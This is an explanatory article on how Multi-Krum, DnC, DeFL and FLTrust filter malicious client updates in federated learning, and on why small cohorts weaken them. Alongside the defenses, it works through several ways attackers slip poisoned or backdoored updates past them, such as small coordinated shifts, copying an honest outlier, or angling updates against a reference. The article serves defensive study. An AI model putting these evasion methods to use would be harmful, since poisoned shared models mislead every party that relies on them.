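# How the number of clients limits statistical defenses against malicious updates in federated learning

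## Federated learning, malicious clients and the size of a cohort

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many parties keep to themselves. Each party, or client, such as a phone, a hospital or a bank, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the resulting change in the model's parameters to a central server, which combines the changes into a new shared model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. By 2019 Google was using it for its Gboard phone keyboard and Apple for the "Hey Siri" voice feature, according to the survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019).

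Because the raw data stays with the clients, the server cannot check how a client computed its update. A client that has a software fault or is controlled by an attacker can send an update that damages the model for everybody. Many defenses therefore compare the updates in a round and distrust those that differ markedly from the rest. The server can judge fairly well what an ordinary update looks like from a hundred updates, but much less well from five, one of which may be the attacker's. The question is how many more attackers these defenses miss, and how many more honest clients they accuse, as the number of clients falls, and why.

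### One round of federated averaging

The standard algorithm is federated averaging, or FedAvg, which McMahan and colleagues introduced in the same paper. Training proceeds in rounds, and a round has five steps in the account that Avent and colleagues give:

1. The server selects clients from those available. A phone may count as available only while it is idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi.
2. The selected clients download the current model, a vector w of d parameters, along with the training program.
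3. Each client trains on its own data. It takes the data in small batches and after each batch shifts the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the model's error. It ends with its own version of the model, w_k, and its update is the difference u_k = w_k − w.
4. The server collects the updates and averages them, with more weight for clients that hold more data.
5. The server adds the average to the old model, and the next round starts from the result.

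If client k holds s_k training examples and the clients of the round hold S between them, the last two steps amount to

w_new = w + Σ (s_k / S) · u_k

*BRFID* (2026), a paper on federated intrusion detection, points out that FedAvg assumes clients act in good faith and has no mechanism to detect, filter or discount a hostile update.

If five clients with equal amounts of data each send an update for a single parameter, one malicious client can reverse the result. Say the four honest clients send 0.8, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.2, which average 1, and the fifth sends −99. The average of all five is −19, so the parameter moves nineteen times as far as the honest updates alone would have moved it, in the opposite direction. If the same malicious client is among 99 honest ones whose updates also average 1, the average is 0 and the parameter doesn't change that round. In general, if the honest updates average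 m and one malicious client sends x, that client shifts the plain average of n updates by (x − m)/n, which is −20 with five clients and −1 with a hundred. If the average is instead weighted by unequal amounts of data, a malicious client with half of all the examples has a weight of one half, and its −99 shifts the average by −50 regardless of the number of clients.

The larger group gives less protection than this suggests, because the rogue client can send a value far below −99. By sending −1,999, it can drag the average of a hundred clients down to −19. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that if the server combines updates by any fixed weighted sum with non-zero weights, a single client that knows the other updates can make the result equal any vector it likes. But in a larger group the attacker has to send a more extreme value, which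 is easier to detect. A value of −1,999 stands out among values near 1, and a crude cap on the size of updates would limit its effect. Updates that lie just inside or just outside the range of honest ones are harder to handle, and for those the server needs a good estimate of that range.

### Byzantine clients and poisoning

In computer science, a Byzantine component of a distributed system is one that may do anything. In federated learning, a Byzantine client may send any vector as its update, and f is the number of such clients in a round. Blanchard and colleagues attribute Byzantine behavior to stalled processes and biases in how the data samples are spread over the machines, as well as to malice. They assume the worst case, in which the Byzantine clients know the server's rule and the honest updates, and work together. A guarantee that holds under these assumptions also holds against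 a careless attacker or a broken sensor. The server usually doesn't know which clients are Byzantine or how many there are, and *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025) analyzes this setting.

Poisoning is the deliberate corruption of training. Untargeted poisoning is meant to make the model worse overall. A backdoor preserves the model's overall accuracy but changes its behavior on a few chosen inputs. In an example from Avent and colleagues, an image classifier labels green cars as birds and gets everything else right. An attacker can tamper with a client's data or directly with its update. The server receives an altered update in either case, so a defense against arbitrary updates covers both.

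Backdoors, a kind of targeted attack, are harder to notice than untargeted attacks. Avent and colleagues describe work by Bhagoji and co-authors in which attackers who held 10% of the participating devices planted a backdoor despite anomaly detectors at the server. The attackers' updates looked and largely behaved like ordinary ones. Avent and colleagues add that defenses built for untargeted attacks often fail against targeted ones. A detection figure therefore means little unless the reader knows which attack it was measured against.

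### Why honest updates differ

Real clients' data is heterogeneous, or non-IID ("not independent and identically distributed"), meaning that it doesn't all come from the same distribution. McMahan and colleagues considered it a defining property of the field that no single user's data represents the population. If all clients drew their data at random from one common pool, honest updates would differ only because of random sampling, and more data per client would make them more alike.

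Clients' data differ in several ways. Some labels are common on one client and absent on another, as photographs of kangaroos are common in Australia. The same label can look different from place to place, since parked cars have snow on them in some regions and never in others. People can label the same thing differently, for instance when they judge the sentiment of a sentence. Some clients also have far more data than others. Each of these differences makes the honest updates less alike, and extra training data on each client does not correct this.

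The central difficulty for a defense that looks for outliers is that, with only a few clients, the server cannot tell from the updates alone whether an outlier is malicious or comes from an honest client with unusual data. If one hospital in a federation of five treats only children, its update may well be further from the other four than a careful attacker's would be. A federation of a hundred might include several children's hospitals, and the similarity between their updates would suggest that they were honest.

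### Federation size and cohort size

"The number of clients" can mean the federation size N, which is the number of clients enrolled, or the cohort size n, which is the number whose updates reach the server in a given round. (Notation varies between papers. McMahan and colleagues write K for the number of enrolled clients and use n for the number of training examples.) A defense that compares updates within one round has only n updates to work with, however large N is.

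How N and n relate depends on the type of federation. In a cross-silo federation, the clients are organizations, typically between two and a hundred of them according to a table by Avent and colleagues. Normally all of them take part in every round, so n = N. *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice* (Kuo, Yadav and Smith, 2025) describes the usual synchronous procedure, in which the next round starts only after every update has arrived. In a cross-device federation, the clients are phones or similar devices, perhaps millions of them, and the server samples a small fraction each round, so n is far below N.

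Avent and colleagues write that an adversary with a single client may be insignificant in the cross-device setting but have enormous impact in the cross-silo one. One compromised phone among millions may never be sampled, and if it is, it will probably be sampled only once. A compromised bank in a federation of eight sends an update in every round and can adapt as training goes on.

### Limiting influence and naming culprits

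A defense can protect the model without identifying the malicious client. The five updates in the earlier example were −99, 0.8, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.2. Their median is 0.9, close to the honest average of 1. A trimmed mean, which drops the largest and smallest values of each parameter and averages the rest, discards −99 and also the honest 1.2, and gives 0.93. Both methods are robust aggregation rules. Byzantine detection methods instead flag particular clients and exclude them. *A Survey of Trustworthy Federated Learning* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) treats the two as separate families, with a group of hybrids between them. A rule that protects the model well can be useless for detection, so the median would not help a consortium of hospitals find out whose system has an intruder in it.

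Two rates measure how accurately a defense identifies malicious clients. Suppose 20 clients send updates, 4 of the clients are malicious, and the server flags 5 clients.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious updates | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Honest updates | 2 | 14 | 16 |

The detection rate is the share of malicious updates that the server flags, here 3 of 4, or 75%. The false-alarm rate is the share of honest updates that it flags, here 2 of 16, or 12.5%. The two rates need to be read together, since a server that flags every client detects every attacker. Even when the false-alarm rate is low, most of the flagged clients can be honest if attackers are rare. In the table, 2 of the 5 flagged clients are honest. With the same two rates and one attacker among 100 clients, the server would flag about 12 honest clients in an average round and catch the attacker in three rounds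 out of four, so about 94% of the clients it flagged would be honest.

Detection and false-alarm rates are coarse in a small cohort. With one attacker among five clients, the detection rate in a single round is either 0 or 100%, and each honest client flagged adds 25 percentage points to the false-alarm rate. Each false alarm also removes a quarter of the honest updates from that round.

False alarms fall unevenly on honest clients. *PVBRF-ID* (2026), a system for detecting intrusions in oilfield companies' networks, rejects updates whose length exceeds a bound. At the tightest setting tested, it rejected 43.5% of honest updates. It accepted 82.4% of updates from the third of sites whose mix of data was closest to the server's reference, but only 33.7% from the most unusual third. The sites it rejected most often had the examples of rare attacks that the shared model most needed. At the loosest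 setting, it rejected only 0.9% of honest updates, and the model did slightly better both without an attack and against clients that reversed the sign of their updates. These results cover one system and one simple attack, and a subtler attack might have done more damage under the looser bound.

### Where a picture of normal can come from

A defense needs some standard for what an honest update looks like, whether it caps updates or flags clients as malicious. This standard can come from broadly three sources, and *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) describes examples of each.

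Most commonly, the server compares each client's update with those from other clients in the same round. The trimmed mean and Multi-Krum, a rule that favors updates with close neighbors, both work this way. The server needs no data of its own and no record of earlier rounds, but it does need enough honest clients that resemble one another.

The server can instead train on a small trusted dataset, called a root dataset, to produce a reference update. FLTrust scores each client by how well its update agrees with that reference. This removes the need for an honest majority, but the quality of the reference depends on the root dataset. *FL-OA* (2026), which describes a design where an outside party audits the updates, warns that root data usually has a different distribution from the clients' data. This makes the reference differ from honest updates, so malicious ones are harder to detect.

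The remaining option is to compare a client with its own past updates. FLDetector predicts each client's next update from its previous one and from how the shared model has changed since, then measures how far the actual update is from the prediction. A client whose updates repeatedly differ from the predictions accumulates a high suspicion score. The method needs the same clients to return round after round, so it suits cross-silo federations but is impractical for most cross-device ones. In its last step, FLDetector groups the clients by score and treats the group with the higher average as malicious, so it still depends on comparing clients with each other and therefore on how many there are.

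### Three effects of a small cohort

If a defense catches fewer attackers with five clients than with a hundred, any of three mechanisms could be responsible, and reports of experiments often don't distinguish among them.

One effect of cohort size, the ratio effect, is that each attacker makes up a larger share of a smaller cohort. A single attacker is 1% of a cohort of a hundred but 20% of a cohort of five. Three attackers make up 3% of the larger cohort but a majority of the smaller one. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients* assumes that fewer than half of the clients are Byzantine, on the ground that the problem is otherwise intractable. Under that limit, a cohort of five can include at most two attackers.

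Holding the share of attackers at 20% removes the ratio effect and isolates the sample-noise effect. A cohort of 5 then has 4 honest clients, and a cohort of 100 has 80. If honest updates scatter independently around their true average with standard deviation σ, the average of 4 typically misses it by σ/√4, or 0.50σ, and the average of 80 by σ/√80, or 0.11σ. The typical error in the server's estimate of a normal update is therefore about four and a half times larger in the small cohort. As a result, a malicious update can go undetected, and an unusual honest one can fall outside the range that the server treats as normal.

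The last mechanism is random variation in which clients take part, which arises only when n is smaller than N. *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning* (Maric and Abbas, 2026) models participation as a random draw. If a fraction q of a large federation is Byzantine and k clients take part in a round, the Byzantine share of those clients has a variance of roughly q(1 − q)/k. For q = 10%, the standard deviation is about 13 percentage points with five clients and 3 with a hundred. In this model, a cohort of five has a malicious majority in about 0.9% of rounds, even though 90% of enrolled clients are honest. Maric and Abbas note that such a round breaks the assumptions behind a defense, but the attack may still fail.

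An experiment that keeps one attacker and cuts the cohort from a hundred clients to five changes both the share of attackers and the noise, so their effects can't be separated. Fixing the share of attackers isolates the effect of noise, but only at shares a small cohort can have. In a cohort of five, the smallest nonzero share is 20%. Having every client take part in every round removes the chance variation in how many attackers are sampled. A phone network can reduce both this variation and the noise by sampling more clients per round. A federation of five hospitals has no more clients to sample, so it must either recruit more or find other evidence that an update is malicious.

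## How Multi-Krum, DnC, DeFL and FLTrust decide what is normal

Multi-Krum, DnC and DeFL compare the updates in a round with each other, while FLTrust compares each update with a reference update. All four give every client some kind of score, but only FLTrust's score stays the same when other clients join or leave.

The rules are easier to compare using an invented federation of five hospitals. The model has two parameters, so each update is a pair of numbers. Hospitals A, B and C treat a general mix of patients, an attacker controls D, and E treats only children.

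| Hospital | Update |
|---|---|
| A | (1.0, 0.1) |
| B | (1.0, −0.1) |
| C | (1.1, 0.0) |
| D (malicious) | (−0.5, 0.0) |
| E (children) | (1.0, 2.0) |

The average of the four honest updates is (1.03, 0.50). An ideal defense would discard D and keep E, because almost all of the change in the second parameter comes from E's patients.

### Multi-Krum

Blanchard and colleagues designed Krum and its variant Multi-Krum on the assumption that honest updates lie close together. The server needs the n updates and a number f, its upper bound on how many of them are malicious. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, give Krum's score for client i as

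s_i = Σ ‖u_j − u_i‖², summed over the n − f − 2 updates u_j nearest to u_i

A low score means an update has close neighbors. If exactly f clients are malicious, an honest client has n − f − 1 honest peers, enough to fill its list of neighbors. Krum takes the update with the lowest score as the round's result and ignores the others. Multi-Krum keeps several updates and averages them.

Multi-Krum has two versions. In the single-pass version, the server scores all the updates once and keeps those with the lowest scores. *Quantifying and Enhancing the Security of Federated Learning* (Shejwalkar, 2023) and *DeFL* (Yan, Wang and colleagues) describe a repeated version, in which the server picks one update by Krum, moves it to a selection set and runs Krum again on the rest. If the server recalculates the number of neighbors each time, that number falls by one with every pick. With n = 5 and f =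 1, it goes from two to one to zero, so the server can use scores for only two picks. The examples below use the single-pass version and assume that the server keeps n − f updates. The server can be set to keep fewer, but it then rejects more honest clients.

Suppose ten clients each send one number to a server that runs Multi-Krum with f = 2. Eight honest clients send 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3, and two attackers both send 3.0. Each update's score is the sum of its squared distances to its six nearest neighbors. For an update of 1.0, these are 0, 0.01, 0.01, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.09, which sum to 0.19. The honest updates at the edges, 0.7 and 1.3, each score 0.64. Each attacker's nearest neighbor is the other attacker, at distance zero, but its other five neighbors are honest clients, and their distances raise its score to 17.74. The server rejects the two attackers' updates and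 averages the other eight, which gives 1.0.

It would have rejected two updates even if there had been no attackers. If a ≤ f clients are malicious and the server rejects all of them, it still rejects f − a honest clients to fill its quota of f. The false-alarm rate is then (f − a)/(n − a), or higher if an attacker gets through.

| Cohort size n | Setting f | Attackers present | Honest clients rejected | False-alarm rate |
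|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 0 of 8 | 0% |
| 10 | 2 | 1 | 1 of 9 | 11% |
| 10 | 2 | 0 | 2 of 10 | 20% |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| 100 | 20 | 0 | 20 of 100 | 20% |
| 100 | 1 | 0 | 1 of 100 | 1% |

A server that guards against a fixed share of attackers therefore discards that share of honest updates in a round without an attack, however many clients it has. But a server with a hundred clients can choose to guard against one attacker and lose only 1% of the updates, while a server with five must lose 20% to get any protection. In a cross-silo federation, the server is also likely to discard the update from the same client every time, the one with the most unusual data.

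The five hospitals are the smallest cohort that Krum's proof allows for one attacker (n = 5, f = 1), so each score depends on only two neighbors. Hospitals A, B and C score 0.06 or less, the malicious D scores 4.52 and the children's hospital E scores 7.62. The server rejects E, which has the highest score, and keeps D. An attacker here only has to look less unusual than the most unusual honest client to avoid rejection. The four remaining updates average (0.65, 0.00), which is farther from the honest average than (0.72, 0.40), the plain average of all five.

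A second children's hospital would not necessarily help. If the cohort contained two copies of each hospital, with n = 10 and f = 2, each children's hospital would match the other perfectly, but its score would also include five updates from outside the pair. That score would be 19.65, compared with 11.60 for each attacker, so the server would reject both children's hospitals. With a hundred clients and f = 20, each score covers 78 neighbors, which a small group of similar clients can't fill. Multi-Krum therefore benefits little when a large federation contains several clients of the same unusual kind.

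Attackers who send identical updates help each other somewhat, because each gives the others a neighbor at distance zero. A lone attacker among five clients has no such neighbor. With two attackers among ten clients, each has one among the six neighbors that count toward its score, and with twenty among a hundred, each has 19 among 78. In this respect, a larger cohort with the same share of attackers is slightly worse off.

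A large number of parameters creates another weakness. If each honest update equals a common value m plus independent noise with standard deviation σ in each of d parameters, the squared distance between two honest updates is about 2dσ². An attacker who knows m can send m plus a shift of length δ, and its squared distance from an honest update is about dσ² + δ². This is no larger than the squared distance between two honest updates as long as δ is at most σ√d. With a million parameters and σ = 0.001, the attacker can shift its update by 1 in a direction of its choice, however many clients there are, while an honest update typically strays by only 0.001 in that direction.

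Shejwalkar designed an attack that exploits this weakness. All the malicious clients send the same update, and the attacker searches for the largest shift at which Multi-Krum still selects every one of them. In a test on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, 10 of the 50 clients were malicious. The attack reduced the model's accuracy by 36.8 percentage points, from 67.6% to 30.8%, when the attacker knew the honest updates, and by 35.3 points when the attacker did not.

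### DnC

Shejwalkar proposed DnC (Divide-and-Conquer) to counter such attacks. Malicious updates that all push in one direction may stand out along that direction even if their overall distance from the other updates is unremarkable. DnC looks for the direction in which the updates vary most and removes the clients whose updates lie farthest out along it.

The server needs the n updates, the assumed number of malicious clients f, a multiplier c that sets how many clients to remove, a sample size b and a number of repetitions. Each repetition has five steps:

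1. Pick b of the d parameters at random and ignore the others.
2. Average the n shortened updates to get μ, and subtract μ from each of them.
3. Stack the results as the rows of a table with n rows and b columns, and compute its top right singular vector v. This is the direction of length 1 along which the rows have the largest sum of squared projections.
4. Give client i the score s_i = ⟨u_i − μ, v⟩², its squared distance from the average along v.
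5. Remove the c·f clients with the highest scores and record the rest as good.

After the last repetition, the server averages the full updates of the clients it classified as good every time. The random sampling keeps the calculation manageable, since a singular value decomposition of full-length updates would need memory and time that grow with d³. It also makes the filter harder to anticipate, because an attacker who knows the algorithm still doesn't know which parameters the server will pick.

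Like Multi-Krum, DnC removes a fixed number of clients in each repetition, whether or not there is an attack. More repetitions can remove more clients. If c·f = 1 and three repetitions each remove a different client, only two of five clients remain. Shejwalkar's tests used a single repetition, with b = 10,000, so they don't show how often repetitions remove different clients.

The hospital example has only two parameters, so the server can use both. The average of the five updates is (0.72, 0.40). Relative to this average, the malicious D is at (−1.22, −0.40) and the children's hospital E is at (0.28, 1.60). The direction of greatest variation is about (0.34, 0.94), which is mostly the second parameter, because E differs from the others in that parameter. E's score is 2.56 and D's is 0.62, so the server again removes E and keeps D.

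E could dominate the calculation because five updates can vary in only a few directions. After the server subtracts the average, the n rows add up to zero, so each row is determined by the rest and they span at most n − 1 directions. Five updates with 10,000 sampled parameters vary in at most four directions, and the direction with the most variation accounts for at least a quarter of the total. With a hundred updates there can be 99 directions, and the top one may account for little more than 1%.

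The more clients there are, the further one client must be from the rest to set the top direction. Suppose one of n clients sits at a distance D from the others, which vary with standard deviation σ along their main direction, and that D is measured in a different direction. After centering, the unusual client contributes a sum of squares of D²(n − 1)/n along its direction, mostly through its own row. The ordinary variation contributes about (n − 1)σ² along the main direction. The unusual client therefore sets the top direction once D exceeds roughly σ√n, which is 2.2σ with five clients and 10σ with a hundred.

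If f attackers coordinate, however, and all sit at the same distance D, together they contribute D²f(n − f)/n. Twenty attackers among a hundred clients set the top direction once D exceeds about 2.5σ, close to the figure for one attacker among five. In the larger cohort, a modest shift by 20% of the clients therefore shows up clearly, while a single odd hospital mostly does not. In a cohort of five, one odd hospital is 20% of the clients, and its update can be geometrically identical to an attack. The calculation assumes that the ordinary spread is known, but in practice noise in a handful of updates also turns the top direction.

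Shejwalkar supports the method with a condition under which it can separate the two groups. If a share ε of the updates is malicious and no direction has a variance above σ² in either group, the groups are separable when

‖μ_B − μ_M‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

where μ_B and μ_M are the averages of the honest and the malicious distributions. At ε = 20% the averages must be at least 5.5σ apart. Attackers may survive below that distance, but in the experiments the updates that escaped removal were generally too close to the honest average to do much harm. The condition doesn't contain n, because it describes two whole distributions and makes no allowance for how few updates the server has from each.

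With ten of 50 clients sampled per round, the strongest attack reduced DnC's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 3.4 points, from 64.6%, and Multi-Krum's by up to 22.2 points. However, all the clients in this test drew their data from the same distribution, so none was an honest outlier like the children's hospital. On FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters in which each client holds one person's writing, Shejwalkar sampled 60 clients per round, and an attacker who knew the honest updates reduced accuracy from 86.6% to 7.3%. Against attackers without that knowledge, the worst loss was 12.7 points. The honest updates did not share a common direction, so the malicious ones didn't stand out, even with six times as many clients per round.

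### DeFL

DeFL here refers to the defense that Yan and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference in 2023, not to the unrelated federated learning systems with the same name. Multi-Krum and DnC treat an update as one long list of numbers, while DeFL compares clients one layer of the neural network at a time, on the premise that attacks affect some layers more than others.

For client i and layer j, the server computes the approximate change in training loss that one step of learning would produce:

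F_ij ≈ −η‖g_ij‖²

Here g_ij is the client's gradient for that layer, the direction and steepness of the change in loss, and η is the learning rate. A network with L layers gives L such numbers per client, and Yan and colleagues call this list the client's federated gradient norm vector. It reduces millions of parameters to a handful of values, so comparing clients takes little compute. But the norm measures only the gradient's length, which doesn't change when the sign is reversed, so a client that reversed an otherwise honest update would have the same vector. None of the four attacks tested in the paper is a plain reversal.

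To find malicious clients, the DeFL server looks for outliers in each layer. It computes the slope of a regression line between client i's value and the value of each client in the cohort, averages these slopes into an index, and marks the layer as an outlier if the client's index "deviates significantly from others." The description doesn't specify how large the deviation must be or which observations enter the regression. The formula supplies only one value per client and layer, which is not enough to compute a slope. Anyone applying DeFL to a small cohort would have to decide on both the threshold and the observations, and both affect the false-alarm rate.

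The server then flags any client for which all L layers are outliers. If there is none, it lowers the requirement to L − 1 layers, then L − 2, and so on until it flags at least one client. DeFL therefore has no fixed quota like Multi-Krum's, but it always flags at least one client. When nobody is attacking, it flags at least one honest client in every round, so the false-alarm rate is at least 3% with 32 clients and 20% with five.

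What happens to a flagged client depends on the stage of training. Research on neural networks has found that damage during the first rounds can be permanent, however long training continues afterwards, and Yan and colleagues call these rounds critical learning periods. The server averages the norm vectors over the cohort, weighted by each client's amount of data, and adds up the layers to get a total F(t) for round t. It treats the round as critical if

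(F(t) − F(t−1)) / F(t−1) ≥ δ

with δ = 0.05 by default, so a growth of 5% or more since the previous round is enough. Malicious clients also contribute to this total. With equal amounts of data, one client among five can push the total over the threshold by increasing its own value by 25%, while one among 32 would need an increase of 160%. Ordinary fluctuations at a single site can do the same in a small cohort.

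In a critical round, a flagged client gets a weight of zero. In later rounds the server reduces its weight according to its record:

p_i = α_i / (α_i + β_i)

Both α_i and β_i start at 1. The server adds 1 to α_i each time it clears the client and 1 to β_i each time it flags it. A client with eight clearances and two flags has a weight of 9/12, or 0.75, and keeps that weight in a critical round if it isn't flagged. This softens the effect of an occasional false alarm, but an honest hospital that the server flags every time still sees its weight fall to 1/12 after ten rounds. The server then multiplies p_i by the client's share of the data and adds up the weighted models. As printed, the formula doesn't rescale these weights to add up to one. An implementation would need to rescale them to keep every parameter from shrinking.

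Yan and colleagues tested DeFL with 128 clients, of which the server selected 32 per round, 4 of them malicious. Over 200 rounds, the average client took part 50 times, enough to build up a record. Across three image datasets and four attacks, the detection rate was 97% to 100% and the false-alarm rate was 1% to 9%, or about 0.3 to 2.5 of the 28 honest clients per round. Accuracy fell only slightly when the team raised the share of attackers to 31% (10 of 32 clients). The detection and false-alarm rates come from cohorts of 32 with a constant number of attackers and can't be carried over to five clients, where the outlier test can compare each client with only four others.

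### FLTrust

Yan and colleagues list both FLTrust and Multi-Krum as Byzantine-robust aggregation rules, and the two do serve the same purpose. Unlike Multi-Krum, however, FLTrust doesn't score clients by comparing them with each other, a difference that matters in a small cohort.

In each round, the server trains the current model on its root dataset to get the reference update u_0. The root dataset held 100 examples by default in the tests by Cao and colleagues. The server then processes the clients' updates in three steps.

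First it measures how well each update's direction agrees with the reference, using the cosine of the angle between them, and replaces negative values with zero:

TS_i = max(0, ⟨u_i, u_0⟩ / (‖u_i‖ · ‖u_0‖))

The result is the client's trust score. It is 1 for an update in the same direction as the reference and 0 for one at a right angle or beyond. Next, the server rescales every update to the length of the reference:

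ū_i = (‖u_0‖ / ‖u_i‖) · u_i

Finally it takes the average of the rescaled updates, weighted by trust score:

u = Σ TS_i · ū_i / Σ TS_i

The server multiplies this average by a learning rate and adds the result to the model. It doesn't need the value of f and has no quota of clients to reject. If all the updates point roughly the same way as the reference, the average includes all of them.

Suppose the hospitals' server has representative root data and computes a reference update of (1.0, 0.5) from it. The last column below shows the resulting trust scores. A high score counts against an update under Multi-Krum and DnC but in its favor under FLTrust.

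| Hospital | Multi-Krum score | DnC score | FLTrust trust score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.93 |
| B | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.85 |
| C | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.89 |
| D (malicious) | 4.52 | 0.62 | 0 |
| E (children) | 7.62 | 2.56 | 0.80 |

FLTrust removes the attacker and keeps the children's hospital. Its weighted average is (0.97, 0.23), which is much closer to the honest average of (1.03, 0.50) than the (0.65, 0.00) that the peer-based rules gave. The second parameter still changes too little, because E's update was twice as long as the reference and FLTrust rescales it to half its length.

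Each part of the rule blocks a different attack. Cao and colleagues tested variants of FLTrust on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, divided unevenly among 100 clients, 20 of them malicious. The complete rule misclassified 5% or 6% of digits under every attack. Without the cut-off at zero, the error was 28% even with no attack and at least 90% under attack. Without the rescaling, an attacker who magnified its updates pushed the error to 94%. When the server added its own reference to the average with a trust score of 1, an attack designed for FLTrust also pushed the error to 94%. A model trained on the root data alone had an error of 21%, so using the clients' data improved accuracy despite the attackers.

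A client's trust score depends only on its own update and the reference, so the server could score a client even if no others reported. With a single client, Krum would have no neighbors to measure distances to, and DnC's centering would leave only zeros. If 95 more hospitals joined the five, the scores in the last column would not change in that round.

Cohort size does affect the averaging. An attacker who knows or can guess the reference can send an update at 60 degrees to it, which gets a trust score of 0.5 even though most of the update is perpendicular to the reference. Alongside the four honest hospitals, whose scores add up to 3.47, this attacker gets 13% of the total weight. Alongside 99 honest clients with similar scores, it gets 0.6%. This drop is the ratio effect, because the attacker makes up a smaller share of the larger cohort. If attackers remain 20% of the cohort, its size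 affects the average only through sample noise. The attacker's weight also depends on how well honest clients agree with the reference. If their scores were only 0.2 each, the same attacker would have 38% of the weight in a cohort of five.

Cao and colleagues prove a limit on the distance between the model FLTrust trains and the best possible one, and it holds for any number of malicious clients. The part of this limit that remains however long training runs is proportional to 1/√|D_0|, where |D_0| is the number of root examples, and doesn't depend on the number of clients. The proof assumes a bowl-shaped loss function and that the root data and every client's data come from the same distribution. The remaining term also grows with the square root of the number of parameters, so the limit is very loose for a large network with 100 root examples. In practice, FLTrust withstood attacks designed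 against it until about 40% to 60% of clients were malicious, depending on the dataset.

Yan and colleagues make the main objection to FLTrust, which is that the server in a typical federation has no clean root dataset. Cao and colleagues argue that 100 examples are cheap to collect by hand, and they cite Google, which had employees type on Gboard to create such a set. Representative examples are harder to collect for rare diseases, and a server that could easily gather them might have less need of the federation. FLTrust also has no defense if an insider has poisoned the root data.

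Even clean root data may not resemble the clients' data. If the hospitals' server had only adult patients in its root dataset and obtained a reference of (1.0, 0.0), the trust score of the children's hospital would fall from 0.80 to 0.45. Cao and colleagues measured the effect of this bias by drawing a growing share of the root examples from a single class. With MNIST digits spread unevenly across clients, the error stayed at 8% or less under all attacks when one class made up 40% of the root data, compared with 10% in a representative set. At 80%, the model still worked without an attack, with an error of 11%, but the attack designed for FLTrust raised the error to 90%, which is no better than guessing. On CIFAR-10, root data with 80% from one class ruined the model even without an attack.

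All of these tests had 100 clients, so the failures were not due to having too few. More clients could not have prevented them either, because the defense would have scored every additional update against the same biased reference.

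## What the proofs require of a small cohort

FLTrust does not need a minimum number of honest clients, but rules that only compare clients with each other do, and the minimum varies by rule. With three or four clients, some proofs hold only if none of them is malicious.

### How many attackers a rule tolerates

The breakdown point of a rule is the largest share of Byzantine clients it can tolerate before its error can grow without limit. For the plain average it is zero, since one client can move the average any distance. No rule that uses only the updates can tolerate half. Suppose two of four clients send 0 and the other two send 100. Either pair could be the honest one, so any number the server returns could be at least 50 away from the honest average. The attackers could send a larger number in place of 100, so the possible error has no limit. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023) therefore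 assume throughout *Fixing by Mixing* that fewer than half of the clients are Byzantine (f < n/2).

The coordinate-wise median, which takes the median of each parameter separately, works up to this limit and needs only n > 2f. Blanchard and colleagues' proof for Krum needs n ≥ 2f + 3. Bulyan, a later rule that reduces how much an attacker can exploit a large number of parameters, needs n ≥ 4f + 3. It picks n − 2f updates by running Krum repeatedly and then, for each parameter, averages the n − 4f values closest to the median. In the smallest cohort allowed, it averages only three values per parameter.

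| Cohort size n | Largest f, median | Largest f, Krum | Largest f, Bulyan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 50 | 24 | 23 | 11 |

Krum tolerates 46% attackers in a cohort of 50 but only 20% in a cohort of five, because its condition requires a fixed number of extra clients, which is a larger share of a small cohort. Adding a fourth hospital to a consortium of three does not increase the number of attackers that any of these rules can tolerate.

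At n = 4, Krum's condition fails with even one attacker. If Krum is run anyway with f = 1, each score depends on a single nearest neighbor, so an attacker can make any honest client win by copying its update. If hospital C is removed from the earlier example and D copies the update from the children's hospital E, D and E are at distance zero and score 0, while A and B score 0.04. Krum returns E's update, (1.0, 2.0), although the honest average is (1.0, 0.67), and the attacker can repeat this every round. With C included, each score covers two neighbors. D and E then score 3.61 and the three general hospitals score 0.06 or less, so Krum no longer picks E's update.

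Krum's original proof allows for zero malicious clients at n = 4, but this is a limit of that proof, not an impossibility result. In *Byzantine Machine Learning*, Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) prove that if each score covers one more neighbor, Krum's error stays finite whenever n > 2f. A finite error can still be large. In the example with four hospitals, the extra neighbor gives D and E a score of 3.61 each, while the lowest score among the others is A's 3.65, so Krum still returns the children's hospital's update.

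### How large the error can be below the breakdown point

Allouah and colleagues introduced a measure of how much harm remains possible when f is small enough. They call a rule F (f, κ)-robust if, for any n updates and any subset S containing n − f of them,

‖F(u_1, …, u_n) − ū_S‖² ≤ κ · (1/|S|) · Σ ‖u_i − ū_S‖², summed over the clients i in S

where ū_S is the average of the updates in S. The condition has to hold for every such subset because the server doesn't know which n − f clients are honest. In words, the squared distance between the rule's result and the honest average is at most κ times the variance of the honest updates. A κ of 1/4 would limit the error to half an honest standard deviation.

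No rule can make κ as small as one might like. Allouah and colleagues show that

κ ≥ f / (n − 2f)

A cohort of five with one possible attacker shows why. Four clients send 0 and one sends 1. If the client that sent 1 is the attacker, the honest updates have zero variance and the rule has to return 0. But the attacker might be one of the four that sent 0. The honest updates are then 0, 0, 0 and 1, with an average of 1/4 and a variance of 3/16. The rule receives the same five numbers and still returns 0, so its squared error is 1/16, one third of the variance. This is the simplest form of the children's hospital problem, and no method of comparing the five updates can remove it.

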